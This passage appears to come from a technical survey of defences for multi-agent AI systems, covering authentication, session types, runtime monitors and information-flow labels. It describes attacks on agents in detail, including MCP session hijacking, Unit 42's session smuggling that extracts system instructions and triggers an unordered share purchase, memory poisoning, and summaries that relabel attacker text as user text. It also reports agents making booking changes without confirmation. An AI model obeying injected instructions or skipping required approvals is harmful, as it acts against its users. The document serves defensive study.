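In A2A, whoever runs an agent chooses how callers authenticate. The agent card can specify an API key, a bearer token, OAuth or mutual TLS. A company that runs both the planning agent and the payments agent can therefore require certificates from both without waiting for a new version of the protocol. Neither of these surveys covered A2A, so they don't show how many operators do this.

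### Gateways and stored messages

Large services often put a gateway in front of their servers. The client's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and sends it to one of the servers over a different connection. If the client's tag includes a value unique to its connection with the gateway, the server will compute a different value and reject a legitimate login, just as it would if an attacker in the middle had relayed it.

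The gateway can pass the value of the outer connection to the server, but the server must then trust the gateway, and the company may have to update the gateway's software. It is simpler to use the server's certificate as the value, since the company can give every server a copy of the certificate that the gateway presents. Altman and colleagues recommend tls-unique in general but allow this exception where gateways are common. Using the certificate still detects an attacker who has a different certificate, but not one who has stolen the gateway's private key.

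MCP is moving towards such arrangements. According to Model Context Protocol, since the July release an ordinary load balancer can distribute requests among servers and route them by a header called Mcp-Method. The load balancer has to decrypt a request to read that header. DPoP suits this design better than channel binding does, because the proof is a header and can pass through the load balancer unchanged. The server only has to know the public address that the client used to check the htu field.

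DPoP gives less protection against a compromised gateway. The proof covers the type of request and the web address but not the body. An MCP client typically sends its calls as POST requests to one address and puts the tool's name and arguments in the body. A proof made for checking a balance would therefore also be valid for a payment of £48,000. An attacker inside the gateway could hold back the original request and attach its proof to a different one. Developers can extend DPoP to cover more of the request, or sign the message itself.

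Binding credentials to a connection can't authenticate stored messages for later readers, because the connection may have closed days before an agent reads them. A mail server can record that an email's sender logged in properly, but later readers have to trust the server's record. The original tag wouldn't help them much either, because the bank also knows K and could have computed the tag itself, so the tag doesn't prove to anyone else that the agent logged in.

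Supporters of channel binding can fairly reply that it establishes who is at the other end of the connection when a message arrives, and was never meant to preserve the message's history. A company that needs longer-lasting evidence can send signed messages over a bound connection.

### Logins that use two devices

Some logins use two devices on purpose. A television or a program in a text-only terminal can't easily show a login page, so it displays a short code. The user opens the provider's login page on a phone, signs in and types the code, and the provider then issues a token to the first device. Because the phone and the television connect to the provider separately, they share no channel binding that the provider could use to confirm they belong to the same person.

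In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a device-code login on their own computer and sends the code to the victim, perhaps disguised as a code for joining a meeting. The victim types it into the provider's real login page and may also complete a second-factor check. The provider then issues a token for the victim's account to the attacker's computer.

Key-bound tokens don't prevent this attack. The attacker's computer started the login, so it supplied the public key. DPoP would therefore tie the victim's token to the attacker's key, which would protect the token only against theft by others.

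In its guidance on these cross-device flows, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) advises developers to avoid them when they can't reduce the risk enough, and otherwise to combine several protections. One is to check that the two devices are close together. Passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a device, can do this over Bluetooth when someone uses a phone to log in on a nearby laptop, so an attacker in another city would fail the check. The IETF also recommends codes that expire quickly, though these help less if the attacker requests a code only after the victim has replied.

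Proximity checks don't suit an agent that runs in a distant data centre. Model Context Protocol notes that its current authorisation is designed for a person with a browser, while more and more callers are cloud programs acting for someone who isn't present. For such an agent, it is safer to let the user start the request from an account where they have already signed in, so that a stranger can't begin a login and send the user a code to finish it.

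### Which hops of the invoice it protects

In the invoice example, a company could bind credentials at every hop, with different results:

| Hop | What binding protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email to the mail agent | The mail agent's login to its mailbox | Who wrote the email |
| Mail agent to the chat channel | The mail agent's login to the chat platform | Where the claim in the post came from |
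| Planning agent to the payments agent, by A2A | The planning agent's credential | Whether anyone approved the instruction |
| Payments agent to the bank, by MCP | The company's credential for the bank | Whether the new account belongs to the supplier |

Binding credentials to the connection would stop a thief who found the payments agent's token in a debugging log and used it to send instructions straight to the bank. Phoning the supplier wouldn't prevent that theft, which involves no email or invoice. Binding doesn't hinder the thief who sent the email about new bank details, because that thief never steals a credential.

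The last two hops are the best places to start. Each is a direct request between two programs, and someone who steals a credential there can move money immediately. The company can require mutual TLS between its own agents now, but it needs the bank's cooperation to secure the connection to the bank. Until the bank's MCP server accepts key-bound tokens, the company can limit the damage from a stolen token by asking for tokens that expire within minutes and permit only small payments.

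## The case for strict session rules

A message can come from the right sender over a secure connection and still arrive at the wrong time. Suppose the finance director has approved a supplier's invoice, and the planning agent then sends the payments agent a different account number. The planning agent's signature and credential are valid, but a careful clerk would still refuse to change the payee on a form the director had already signed.

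Supporters of strict session rules want software to refuse messages in the same way. Developers would specify in advance which messages are allowed at each step, and ordinary code would reject any others. The rules would also cover session identifiers and any state that outlasts a pause, a handover or a change of channel. In October 2025, researchers published one attack that exploited weak identifiers and another that exploited the lack of rules about steps.

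### What a session identifier proves

Presenting a session ID shows only that the caller knows it. The caller may have received it from the server, found it in a log or guessed it.

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes MCP servers whose session IDs an attacker could collect in advance. The flaw was in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to programs built with the Oat++ web framework. It used each session's address in the computer's memory as the session ID. Computers reuse memory, so when one session closes, a later one may get the same address. The attack had four steps:

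1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs.
2. A victim's client connects and receives an ID that is already on the attacker's list. The client keeps a connection open for the server's answers.
3. The attacker sends requests with that ID. The server treats them as the victim's and sends the answers to the victim.
4. Most clients accept only answers with an expected event number, but they often count up from a low number. The attacker sends many messages with low numbers until the client accepts one.

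The attacker could therefore insert material into the victim's conversation, such as a prompt or a tool result the victim had never requested. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to find an image-processing package. The attacker's requests made the server supply the name of a malicious package, which Claude presented to the user. The answer to the user's own request was dropped.

JFrog recommends unpredictable event identifiers and random session IDs with at least 128 bits of entropy, which an attacker can't realistically guess. Random IDs don't help if an attacker finds one in a log, so the server also has to check on every request that the caller is the one who opened the session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that MCP's own Python toolkit didn't make this check, so any other logged-in user could take over a session with a leaked ID. Key-bound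 tokens would not have prevented that, because the intruder could log in with their own valid token. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, criticised the protocol for leaving developers to decide whether to link a session to an identity at all.

### A payment protocol as a session type

Even a session with the right participants needs rules about what they may send. Session types, which computer scientists have studied since the 1990s, express those rules in a form that a program can check. A session type describes a conversation as a sequence of sends, receives and choices, and gives each item sent a type, such as a whole number or a date.

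Suppose the planning agent asks the payments agent to pay an invoice, and the finance director has to approve the details:

| Step | From | To | Message | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Payments agent | request | Invoice number |
| 2 | Payments agent | Finance director | quote | Invoice number, amount, account |
| 3 | Finance director | Payments agent | approve or reject | None |
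| 4, after approval | Payments agent | Bank | pay | Amount, account |

A program can derive each participant's part from this table. Here is the payments agent's part, where "?" means receive, "!" means send, a full stop means "then", and "&" means that the other party chooses a branch:

```
?request(Invoice) . !quote(Invoice, Money, Account) .
&{ approve: !pay(Money, Account) . end,
   reject: end }
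```

The director's part mirrors it. The director receives the quote and then chooses which answer to send, which the notation marks with "⊕":

```
?quote(Invoice, Money, Account) .
⊕{ approve: end,
   reject: end }
```

If every participant follows a part derived from the same protocol, none receives a message it isn't ready for or waits for one that will never come. A compiler can check an ordinary program against its part before the program runs. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) points out that a compiler can't do this for a language model, so something else has to enforce the model's part while the model runs.

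A runtime monitor is a small program that does this. It handles the agent's messages, keeps track of the current state and accepts only what that state allows:

| Current state | Message the monitor accepts | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | request, from the planning agent | Requested |
| Requested | quote, to the director | Quoted |
| Quoted | approve, from the director | Approved |
| Quoted | reject, from the director | Closed |
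| Approved | pay, to the bank | Closed |

Suppose the payments agent has sent the quote when the planning agent, misled by the thief's email, writes: "The supplier has new bank details. Use this account instead." In the Quoted state, the monitor accepts only a decision from the director, so it rejects the message and stays in that state. The payments agent's model never reads the message. The monitor would also reject a payment sent before approval. It still needs a login or signature to establish that the approval came from the director.

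The types leave one gap. Any well-formed account number has the type "Account", so the payments agent could quote one account and pay another. The monitor must therefore store the quoted values and require the payment to match them exactly.

Under this protocol, the request contains only an invoice number, so it can't carry the thief's account number. The payments agent takes the account from the supplier record. The company would need a separate protocol to change that record, which could require someone to phone the supplier on a known number. An email or chat post might be a good reason to start that protocol, but it could never count as a step in a payment. Session rules can therefore stop a message from gaining authority just because an agent copied it into a more trusted channel.

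### Restricting an agent to the current step

Sikaroudi's Concordat, released in October 2026, is a Python library that applies these ideas to language-model agents. It defines a protocol by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a starting state *s₀*, a set of final states *F* and a transition rule δ. For a state *s* and an action *a*, δ(*s*, *a*) gives the possible next states. If δ(*s*, *a*) is undefined, the agent may not take that action in that state. Before the agent runs, the library checks that every state is reachable and has a route to a final state.

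On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that the current state allows. If the model calls a different tool, it gets an error before the tool has any effect. The model can request a human decision but can't make it. The library also checks agents that developers build by extending existing agents. In Sikaroudi's example, someone adds an "instant refund" tool to a refund agent, and the library rejects the new agent because it could skip the identity check and human approval.

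Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. Another language model played the customer and was instructed to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, for example by saying "just do it and stop asking". The customer would say yes if asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
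|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zero violation counts aren't independent evidence that Concordat works. Concordat unlocked the booking tools when the customer's message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and Sikaroudi used the same test to count violations. That test would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

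The standard agents' results are more informative. These agents had the same policy in their instructions but broke it in about a quarter of runs under pressure. With cooperative customers, neither the standard Haiku agent nor the Concordat version broke it. The benchmark's scoring missed many violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct.

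The differences in tasks passed were not statistically significant, though tests of this size could miss a modest loss. Haiku passed 13 runs with the standard agent but not with the Concordat agent. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before the GPT-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added instructions to keep asking for a clear answer, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

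Concordat enforces one agent's protocol, and Sikaroudi leaves conversations between several agents for future work. Sikaroudi also reviews other 2026 projects, including ZipperGen, which derives each agent's program from a chart of the whole conversation, and XFlow, which uses the protocol's state to control tool calls and human approvals. The theory for groups of agents therefore goes well beyond this test, which had one agent and one simulated customer.

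### Hidden turns in an A2A session

A2A has looser session rules. The server groups related tasks and messages under a context ID. An agent can use this ID to manage what its language model reads, according to A2A's *Life of a Task*. A task can pause while the server waits for more input or a login. Once a task completes, fails, or is cancelled or rejected, it can't restart, so a follow-up request becomes a new interaction with the same context ID.

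These rules cover the life of a task but don't limit what the agents discuss while it is open. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, exploited this in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A user's financial assistant asked a malicious remote research assistant for news about the AI market, and the research assistant added its own turns to the conversation before returning the news.

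In one demonstration, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's entire chat history. The financial assistant's activity log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

In the other demonstration, the research assistant sent "processing requirements" along with the news task. In response, the financial assistant used its share-buying tool to buy 10 shares that the user had not ordered. This version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, something the attacker could have learned from the clarifying questions.

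In both cases the user received the news as expected. Unit 42 could see the extra turns in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat interface would probably hide them. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gave no success rates and had not seen a real case of it.

Verifying the research assistant's identity would not have helped, because the financial assistant meant to contact that agent. A strict protocol for news could allow only one request with a topic and one summary in reply. A monitor would then reject the first clarifying question, and the software could withhold the share-buying tool while a news request was open.

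The drawback is that honest research agents sometimes need to ask what the user meant. A less restrictive protocol could allow two questions with fixed answers, such as whether to cover the past day, week or month. Palo Alto Networks instead recommends "context grounding", in which the client checks whether each new instruction still relates to the original request. This allows freer conversation but depends on a judgement about meaning, and a patient attacker could keep the questions close to the subject. Palo Alto Networks also recommends that a human approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. The director's approval in the payment protocol could work this way.

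### Why MCP dropped its sessions

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) classes A2A and several other agent protocols as keeping session state. MCP's developers, by contrast, removed protocol sessions on 28 July 2026. Alexander, who wrote the proposal, argued that nobody could say when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed them, and web clients typically opened one per page load.

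A server that kept a shopping basket in the session might lose it before the next call or share it between unrelated conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, warned that such sharing could let instructions from one conversation influence another. Several agents shopping together also need one shared basket but separate browsers, which a single session boundary can't provide.

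Few servers seem to have relied on sessions. Alexander reports a survey that used a language model to check 1,000 open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% never referred to the session ID in their own code and only 2.5% used it to store application state.

Under the new rules, a server must be able to process each request without relying on earlier ones. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that a request must include the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, and that the server must reject it if either is missing. The server also can't assume that two requests on the same connection belong to the same conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the server must reject a request if the headers a gateway reads don't match the body. Otherwise, the gateway might authorise one operation while the server carries out another.

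Supporters of A2A's approach can reply that some work is conversational. An agent that plans a trip may need to ask about dates, suggest a hotel and revise the booking, and repeating everything in each message would be awkward. MCP addresses this with explicit handles. In the payment example, a tool called "start_payment" could return the handle "pay_8f3k". The server would store the payment's state and its permitted callers under that handle and check both on every later call.

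Strict session rules can therefore work without protocol sessions. However, an MCP server may no longer change its list of tools because of an earlier call, so it can't wait to reveal a "pay" tool until the director approves. It has to list the tool from the start and refuse calls made before approval. Software on the agent's side can still hide the tool until then, as Concordat does.

### Attacks removed and duties passed on

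The July release removes two kinds of attack, according to *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet company Akamai, written shortly before the release. Attackers can no longer steal protocol session IDs, because the release eliminates them. A malicious server can also no longer interrupt a user with an unexpected question at an arbitrary time, because servers may now ask questions only while handling a client's request.

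That restriction would not stop hidden turns like Unit 42's, since the financial assistant started the exchange itself. An MCP server can still answer a request with a question, then ask another. The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*), so developers have to set one.

Developers also have to protect handles, which appear in more places than session IDs did, including chat logs and the prompts of other agents. Alexander recommends treating a handle like the address of a Google document, which identifies the document but doesn't give everyone access to it. The server should check the caller's login along with the handle on every call. If a server has no logins, anyone who obtains a handle can use it, so its handles should be random and should expire. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that developers who neglect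 these protections have only "moved the risk from one layer to another".

Requests can carry extra information that the protocol doesn't verify. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that labels its own request with the tenant "admin" and the value "authenticated: true". A server that trusts those labels could give an attacker another customer's data. The specification also tells developers not to base security decisions on the name a client gives itself.

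These duties make a well-built server safer than before but leave a careless developer more room for mistakes. Alexander can fairly reply that MCP's sessions never reliably performed these checks. In the oatpp-mcp case, the protocol already required secure session IDs, but the developers used memory addresses anyway.

### What survives a pause, a handover or a new channel

Suppose an MCP server needs confirmation before it deletes three files. It responds to the first request with a question and a block of saved state. The client gets the user's answer, then resends the request with the answer and the saved state attached. Any of the company's servers can finish the job, because the second request contains what they need to resume.

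The saved state passes through the client, which could alter it. In Körbächer's example, the server records that the job is at step 1, with files a, b and c to delete. A malicious client changes this to step 2 and replaces the files with a system file. The server resumes at step 2 as if the user had already confirmed, and deletes the system file.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to treat returned state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects access or the server's decisions, the server must protect it, for example with an HMAC tag computed with the server's own key. The protected data should also include:

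- the identity of the caller
- a short expiry time
- a fingerprint of the original request.

These checks stop another caller from using the state, and stop anyone from attaching it to a different request. The same caller can still submit it twice before it expires, so a server that makes payments must also record which confirmations it has already used.

Developers may not get this protection automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, MCP's Python toolkit has a component that seals outgoing state and checks it on return. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for a beta version of the TypeScript toolkit, that toolkit has an optional helper for the same purpose, with a default expiry of ten minutes, but otherwise applies no protection of its own.

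When one agent hands a conversation to another, the new agent should receive only the steps that remain. If the payments agent hands over after sending the quote, its replacement may wait for the director's decision but may not make a new request or skip to payment. Session-type researchers call this session delegation. Concordat doesn't yet support it, but it does take the new agent's budget out of the old agent's at a handover, so the two can't both spend it.

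A2A's identifiers don't record a message's whole path. MuleSoft's software for agent networks uses brokers, programs that pass work between agents, and each broker issues its own context and task IDs. The broker privately matches these to the next broker's IDs, which the original client never sees. A payments agent at the end of the chain can't use its task ID to find the email that started the work. MuleSoft also lets a caller restore an earlier conversation by reusing its context ID, but only if the broker can establish a stable identity for the user. Without that condition, anyone with the context ID could access the conversation's history.

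An agent would be safer if it kept its refusals and restrictions when a conversation moved to a new channel, and restored permissions only after a fresh identity check. When the Discord impostor opened a new private channel with Ash, the agent was still willing to obey its owner, but its earlier refusals did not carry over. Under the safer rule, an honest owner would occasionally have to log in again, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with an impostor deleting the agent's memory.

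### Free text in a permitted message

The main limit of session rules is that a message can arrive at the right step and still contain harmful text. In the strict news protocol, the research assistant is allowed to send one summary, which could say that the user also wants to buy 10 shares. The monitor would accept the message because the right agent sent a summary at the right time. Withholding the share-buying tool prevents an immediate purchase, but the text may remain in the financial assistant's context window until a later task makes the tool available.

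Supporters reply that developers should give each field the narrowest type that still does the job. In the release candidate for the July version, Model Context Protocol shows a confirmation for deleting files that accepts only true or false. The NSA likewise recommends checking every tool call against a defined format, expected ranges and size limits. Narrow fields leave an attacker with fewer options:

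| Field | Narrow type | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | An ID from the supplier record | Choose the wrong supplier |
| Decision | Approve or reject | Persuade the director to approve |
| Reason for payment | One of ten codes | Choose a misleading code |
| News summary | None that would keep it useful | Insert instructions |

Payments suit this approach because companies have long recorded them on forms with fixed fields. A research summary or a customer's complaint doesn't fit into such fields, and companies often use language models because the models can handle this kind of text. Developers can limit the text's length and where it appears in the conversation, but they can't list every acceptable sentence.

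Restricting the form of an answer also doesn't ensure that the question is accurate. A malicious server could send the question "Delete 3 files?", receive a valid "true" and delete 300. In the payment protocol, ordinary code should therefore generate the director's approval screen directly from the stored amount and account number, with no agent-written description of the payment.

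## The case for tracking data origins outside the model

Signatures, bound credentials and session rules all check a message before a language model reads it. The model then writes new text that those checks don't cover. Supporters of information-flow control argue that a defence has to cover what a model writes as well as what it reads.

The second hop of the invoice example shows why signatures alone can't trace where data came from. Suppose the supplier signs its emails and the mail agent signs its chat posts. The mail agent reads forty emails, some signed and some not, and posts a summary about the new bank details. A signature covers only the exact bytes that were signed, so the supplier's signature doesn't cover the summary. The mail agent's signature shows only who posted it. Neither signature shows which of the forty emails the summary drew on.

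The software that runs the mail agent is better placed than the model to track where data came from. It fetched the emails, so it can record which channel each one came through and keep that record where the model can't edit it. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data, a method Dorothy Denning described for ordinary programs in 1976.

### The rule and the invoice

The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. "Trusted" describes where data came from, not whether it is true. The order T ⊑ U means that T is at least as trusted as U. The method has three steps:

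1. Software labels each input by the channel it arrived on. The user's request and the supplier record get T, and emails from outside get U.
2. Anything made from several inputs gets the least trusted of their labels. If a model writes *z* after reading *x* and *y*, then ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U.
3. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy. A call to tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ may proceed only if ℓ(*f*) ⊑ π(*f*) and ℓ(*a*ᵢ) ⊑ π(*a*ᵢ) for every argument.

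Here ℓ(*f*) is the label of whatever the model had read when it decided to make the call, and π is the least trusted label that the policy accepts. Step 2 is deliberately crude. It assumes that every input influenced each sentence the model wrote, because software can't reliably tell which ones did.

Suppose the policy for the bank tool requires T for the decision to pay and for the account number:

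| Step | What the agent has read | Label of what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent writes the chat post | Its instructions (T), the email (U) | U |
| Planning agent writes the A2A request | Its instructions (T), the post (U) | U |
| Payments agent drafts the bank call | Its instructions (T), the request (U) | U |
| Code checks the account number | Policy requires T | Call refused |

The code never examines the email's wording, so it doesn't matter how convincing the thief was. An agent also can't remove the label by writing "verified" in the post. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system that copies labels along with messages between agents, states that a model's explanation can supply evidence but can't clear a label.

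Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

### How CaMeL and FIDES keep agents useful

This simple version of the rule would stop most agents from doing their jobs. After reading one outside email, the payments agent could no longer pay an invoice that the finance director had approved, because everything it wrote would carry the label U. Two systems from 2025 deal with this by dividing the work between two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but doesn't normally see untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools.

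In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any data. For an invoice, the program might fetch the email, have the second model extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier record and call the bank. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that an interpreter runs the program and tags values from untrusted sources, and security policies check those tags. A thief's email could supply a false amount, but it couldn't add a step to the program. If the program took the account number from the email, the number would be tagged and a policy could stop the payment.

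*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planning model only their names, such as "#read_emails_0". To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner passes that variable to the second model, which stores its summary in another variable. The planner then sends the summary without reading it. The recipient's name came from the user, so it keeps the label T. The planner can open a variable if necessary, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted.

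FIDES can also limit the second model to a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted source because one bit cannot contain an instruction, though a hostile email could still cause a wrong answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The checks reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking:

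| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company has no list of the fields attackers will use. The test is strong evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would label fields correctly.

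Part of the drop in banking is also intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. The benchmark counts this as useful work, but the thief in the invoice example relies on the agent taking payment instructions from a document.

### Successors in 2026

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a gap in CaMeL. When a program fails, CaMeL's planner receives the error message, which may depend on untrusted data, but its next attempt starts with clean labels. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, without a formal guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves that its own interpreter doesn't have this kind of flaw. CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate without them. The new system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many as that with policies on and resisted all but 2 of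 1,296 attacks.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, moves the check to the last moment before an action and applies it to each field separately. Call text that an attacker could have written *W*, and a field that affects the action *X*. The rule is:

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

*D* is a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one particular field. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent reads a log that an attacker could have altered. Code may confirm that a file path in the log exists and release it for the "file path" field. The same log can't fill the "approval" field, even if it contains the word "approved". A summary of the log can't fill that field either, because it keeps the influence of everything in the model's context when the summary was written.

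The payments agent could use the same mechanism to take an invoice number from the email, once code had matched it to an open invoice. The agent would have no release for a new account number. The system also requires separate authority for the call itself, so hostile text can't make the agent send a correct payment twice.

In 400 software tasks, agents using this system completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. Of the 169 failures, 73 came from output that the software couldn't parse, 61 from actions that lacked authorisation and 35 from authorised work that didn't solve the task. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes, again with no unauthorised action in the protected runs. Agents completed 199 safely across six test conditions, so that total isn't the system's own success rate.

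### Summaries that take the user's place

Information can also lose its origin inside a single agent. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so text from documents and from any attacker appeared to come from the user.

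This undermines defences that decide what an agent may do by reading the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, configured to write new permissions for each request. In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the permissions, the rate fell to 59%. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

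A better summariser can't fully solve the problem, and Fei and colleagues proved why. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system allows a payment when the real landlord wrote the notice, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. For any system that sees only the text:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It ranges from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forger imitates the landlord perfectly, the system must accept forged and genuine notices at the same rate.

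In tests on AgentDojo's usual attacks, two recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. Those attacks contained instructions to the agent, which genuine documents rarely contain. When the attacker wrote only data, the models usually didn't flag the account. The email about the supplier's new bank details also contains only data.

In Fei and colleagues' solution, the agent still reads the summary after compaction, but the permission system reads only the user's exact words. Software attaches an HMAC tag to each user message on arrival and carries the message unchanged across the compaction. It also tags the complete list of messages in order, so nobody can replay an old request or drop a cancellation. In 40 attacked runs, this reduced successful attacks from 7 to 0 and increased completed tasks from 9 to 13. The agent completed 19 tasks when the software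 also presented the summary as a tool result. CaMeL, which attaches authority to individual values, allowed 3 of 36 attacks after compaction.

The proof also shows a limit of origin tracking. An email from the supplier and one from a thief arrive in the same inbox, so both get the label U and the code rejects both. To accept the genuine one, the company needs evidence from outside the text, such as a signature made with a known key or a call to a known number.

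### Memory as a delayed message

An agent that saves a note is in effect sending a message to whoever reads it later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent that reads the page saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note.

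Louck identifies three ways a stranger's text can lose its origin in memory. An agent can paraphrase it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several notes that agree with one another. The Arup fraudsters did something like the third when they backed up their story over WhatsApp and email.

The proposed defence labels each note with a fixed level of authority when the agent writes it, based on the channel the information came from. Anything derived from the note keeps that label, however often a model rewrites it. An agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user gives a single-use approval for that exact action. Sources don't count as independent if they share an owner or get their data from the same place.

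Louck checked the design with a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The program established three results:

- If the system judges a note by its content, or by a record of its derivation that paraphrasing can break, an attacker can cause an unauthorised action.
- The same is true if the system doesn't fix the origin when the agent writes the note.
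- With the full design, no unauthorised action occurs in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

The program also verified that no single step can break the safety condition. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions, so the general result isn't fully machine-checked.

The proof assumes that the software labels every channel correctly, that the attacker doesn't control the user's approval channel, and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck let the attacker compromise two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source stopped them.

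In tests with eight models, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised their origin. Louck's system allowed none of these actions and still permitted every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. This result is partly due to the benchmark's design, which supplied correct labels. A test with Mem0, a widely available memory system that rewrites what it stores, is more informative about practical use. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 undefended runs. None succeeded in the protected runs, because the labels were in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't rewrite.

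Louck also reports that a defence in the style of CaMeL and FIDES failed as often as having no defence. Louck assumes such systems treat everything in memory as clean, so the result doesn't apply to a version that stores labels with its notes. Louck's own system covers only one agent's memory. A company whose mail agent writes notes for its payments agent would also need to cover the memory they share.

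### Labels that spread too far

Critics object that untrusted labels spread until they cover everything. An agent that has worked for a week has probably read something from a stranger, and under the simple rule all its later output is untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes two ways to label an agent's memory. One label for a whole session covers every untrusted source but makes an interactive agent impractical. Labeling each note separately is practical, but an attacker may obscure a note's source and so get it a more trusted label than it should have. *AgentKernel* labels each note despite that risk, and also uses the operating system to limit what the agent can do.

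Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and on AgentDojo it removed more unnecessary labels than other methods while letting no attack past its integrity policy. But it also dropped the labels from a small part of the attack data, so it gives up some of the certainty that makes the simple rule attractive.

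Tracking meaning through paraphrase is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) built a test set for it and found that tracking in the style of FIDES detected 54% of real flows, with about half of its alarms correct. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, detected 93.5%, with 92.1% of its alarms correct. The same researchers made the tool and the test, so its results may be inflated. According to Louck, NeuroTaint examines records after the fact, so it can't stop a payment.

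### Blocked tasks and human approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much useful work label checks prevent. Researchers count a task as failed when a check blocks it, then compare the result with an unprotected agent that acts freely. In practice, companies often require a person to approve every important action by such an agent, so a fairer comparison would count the tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone.

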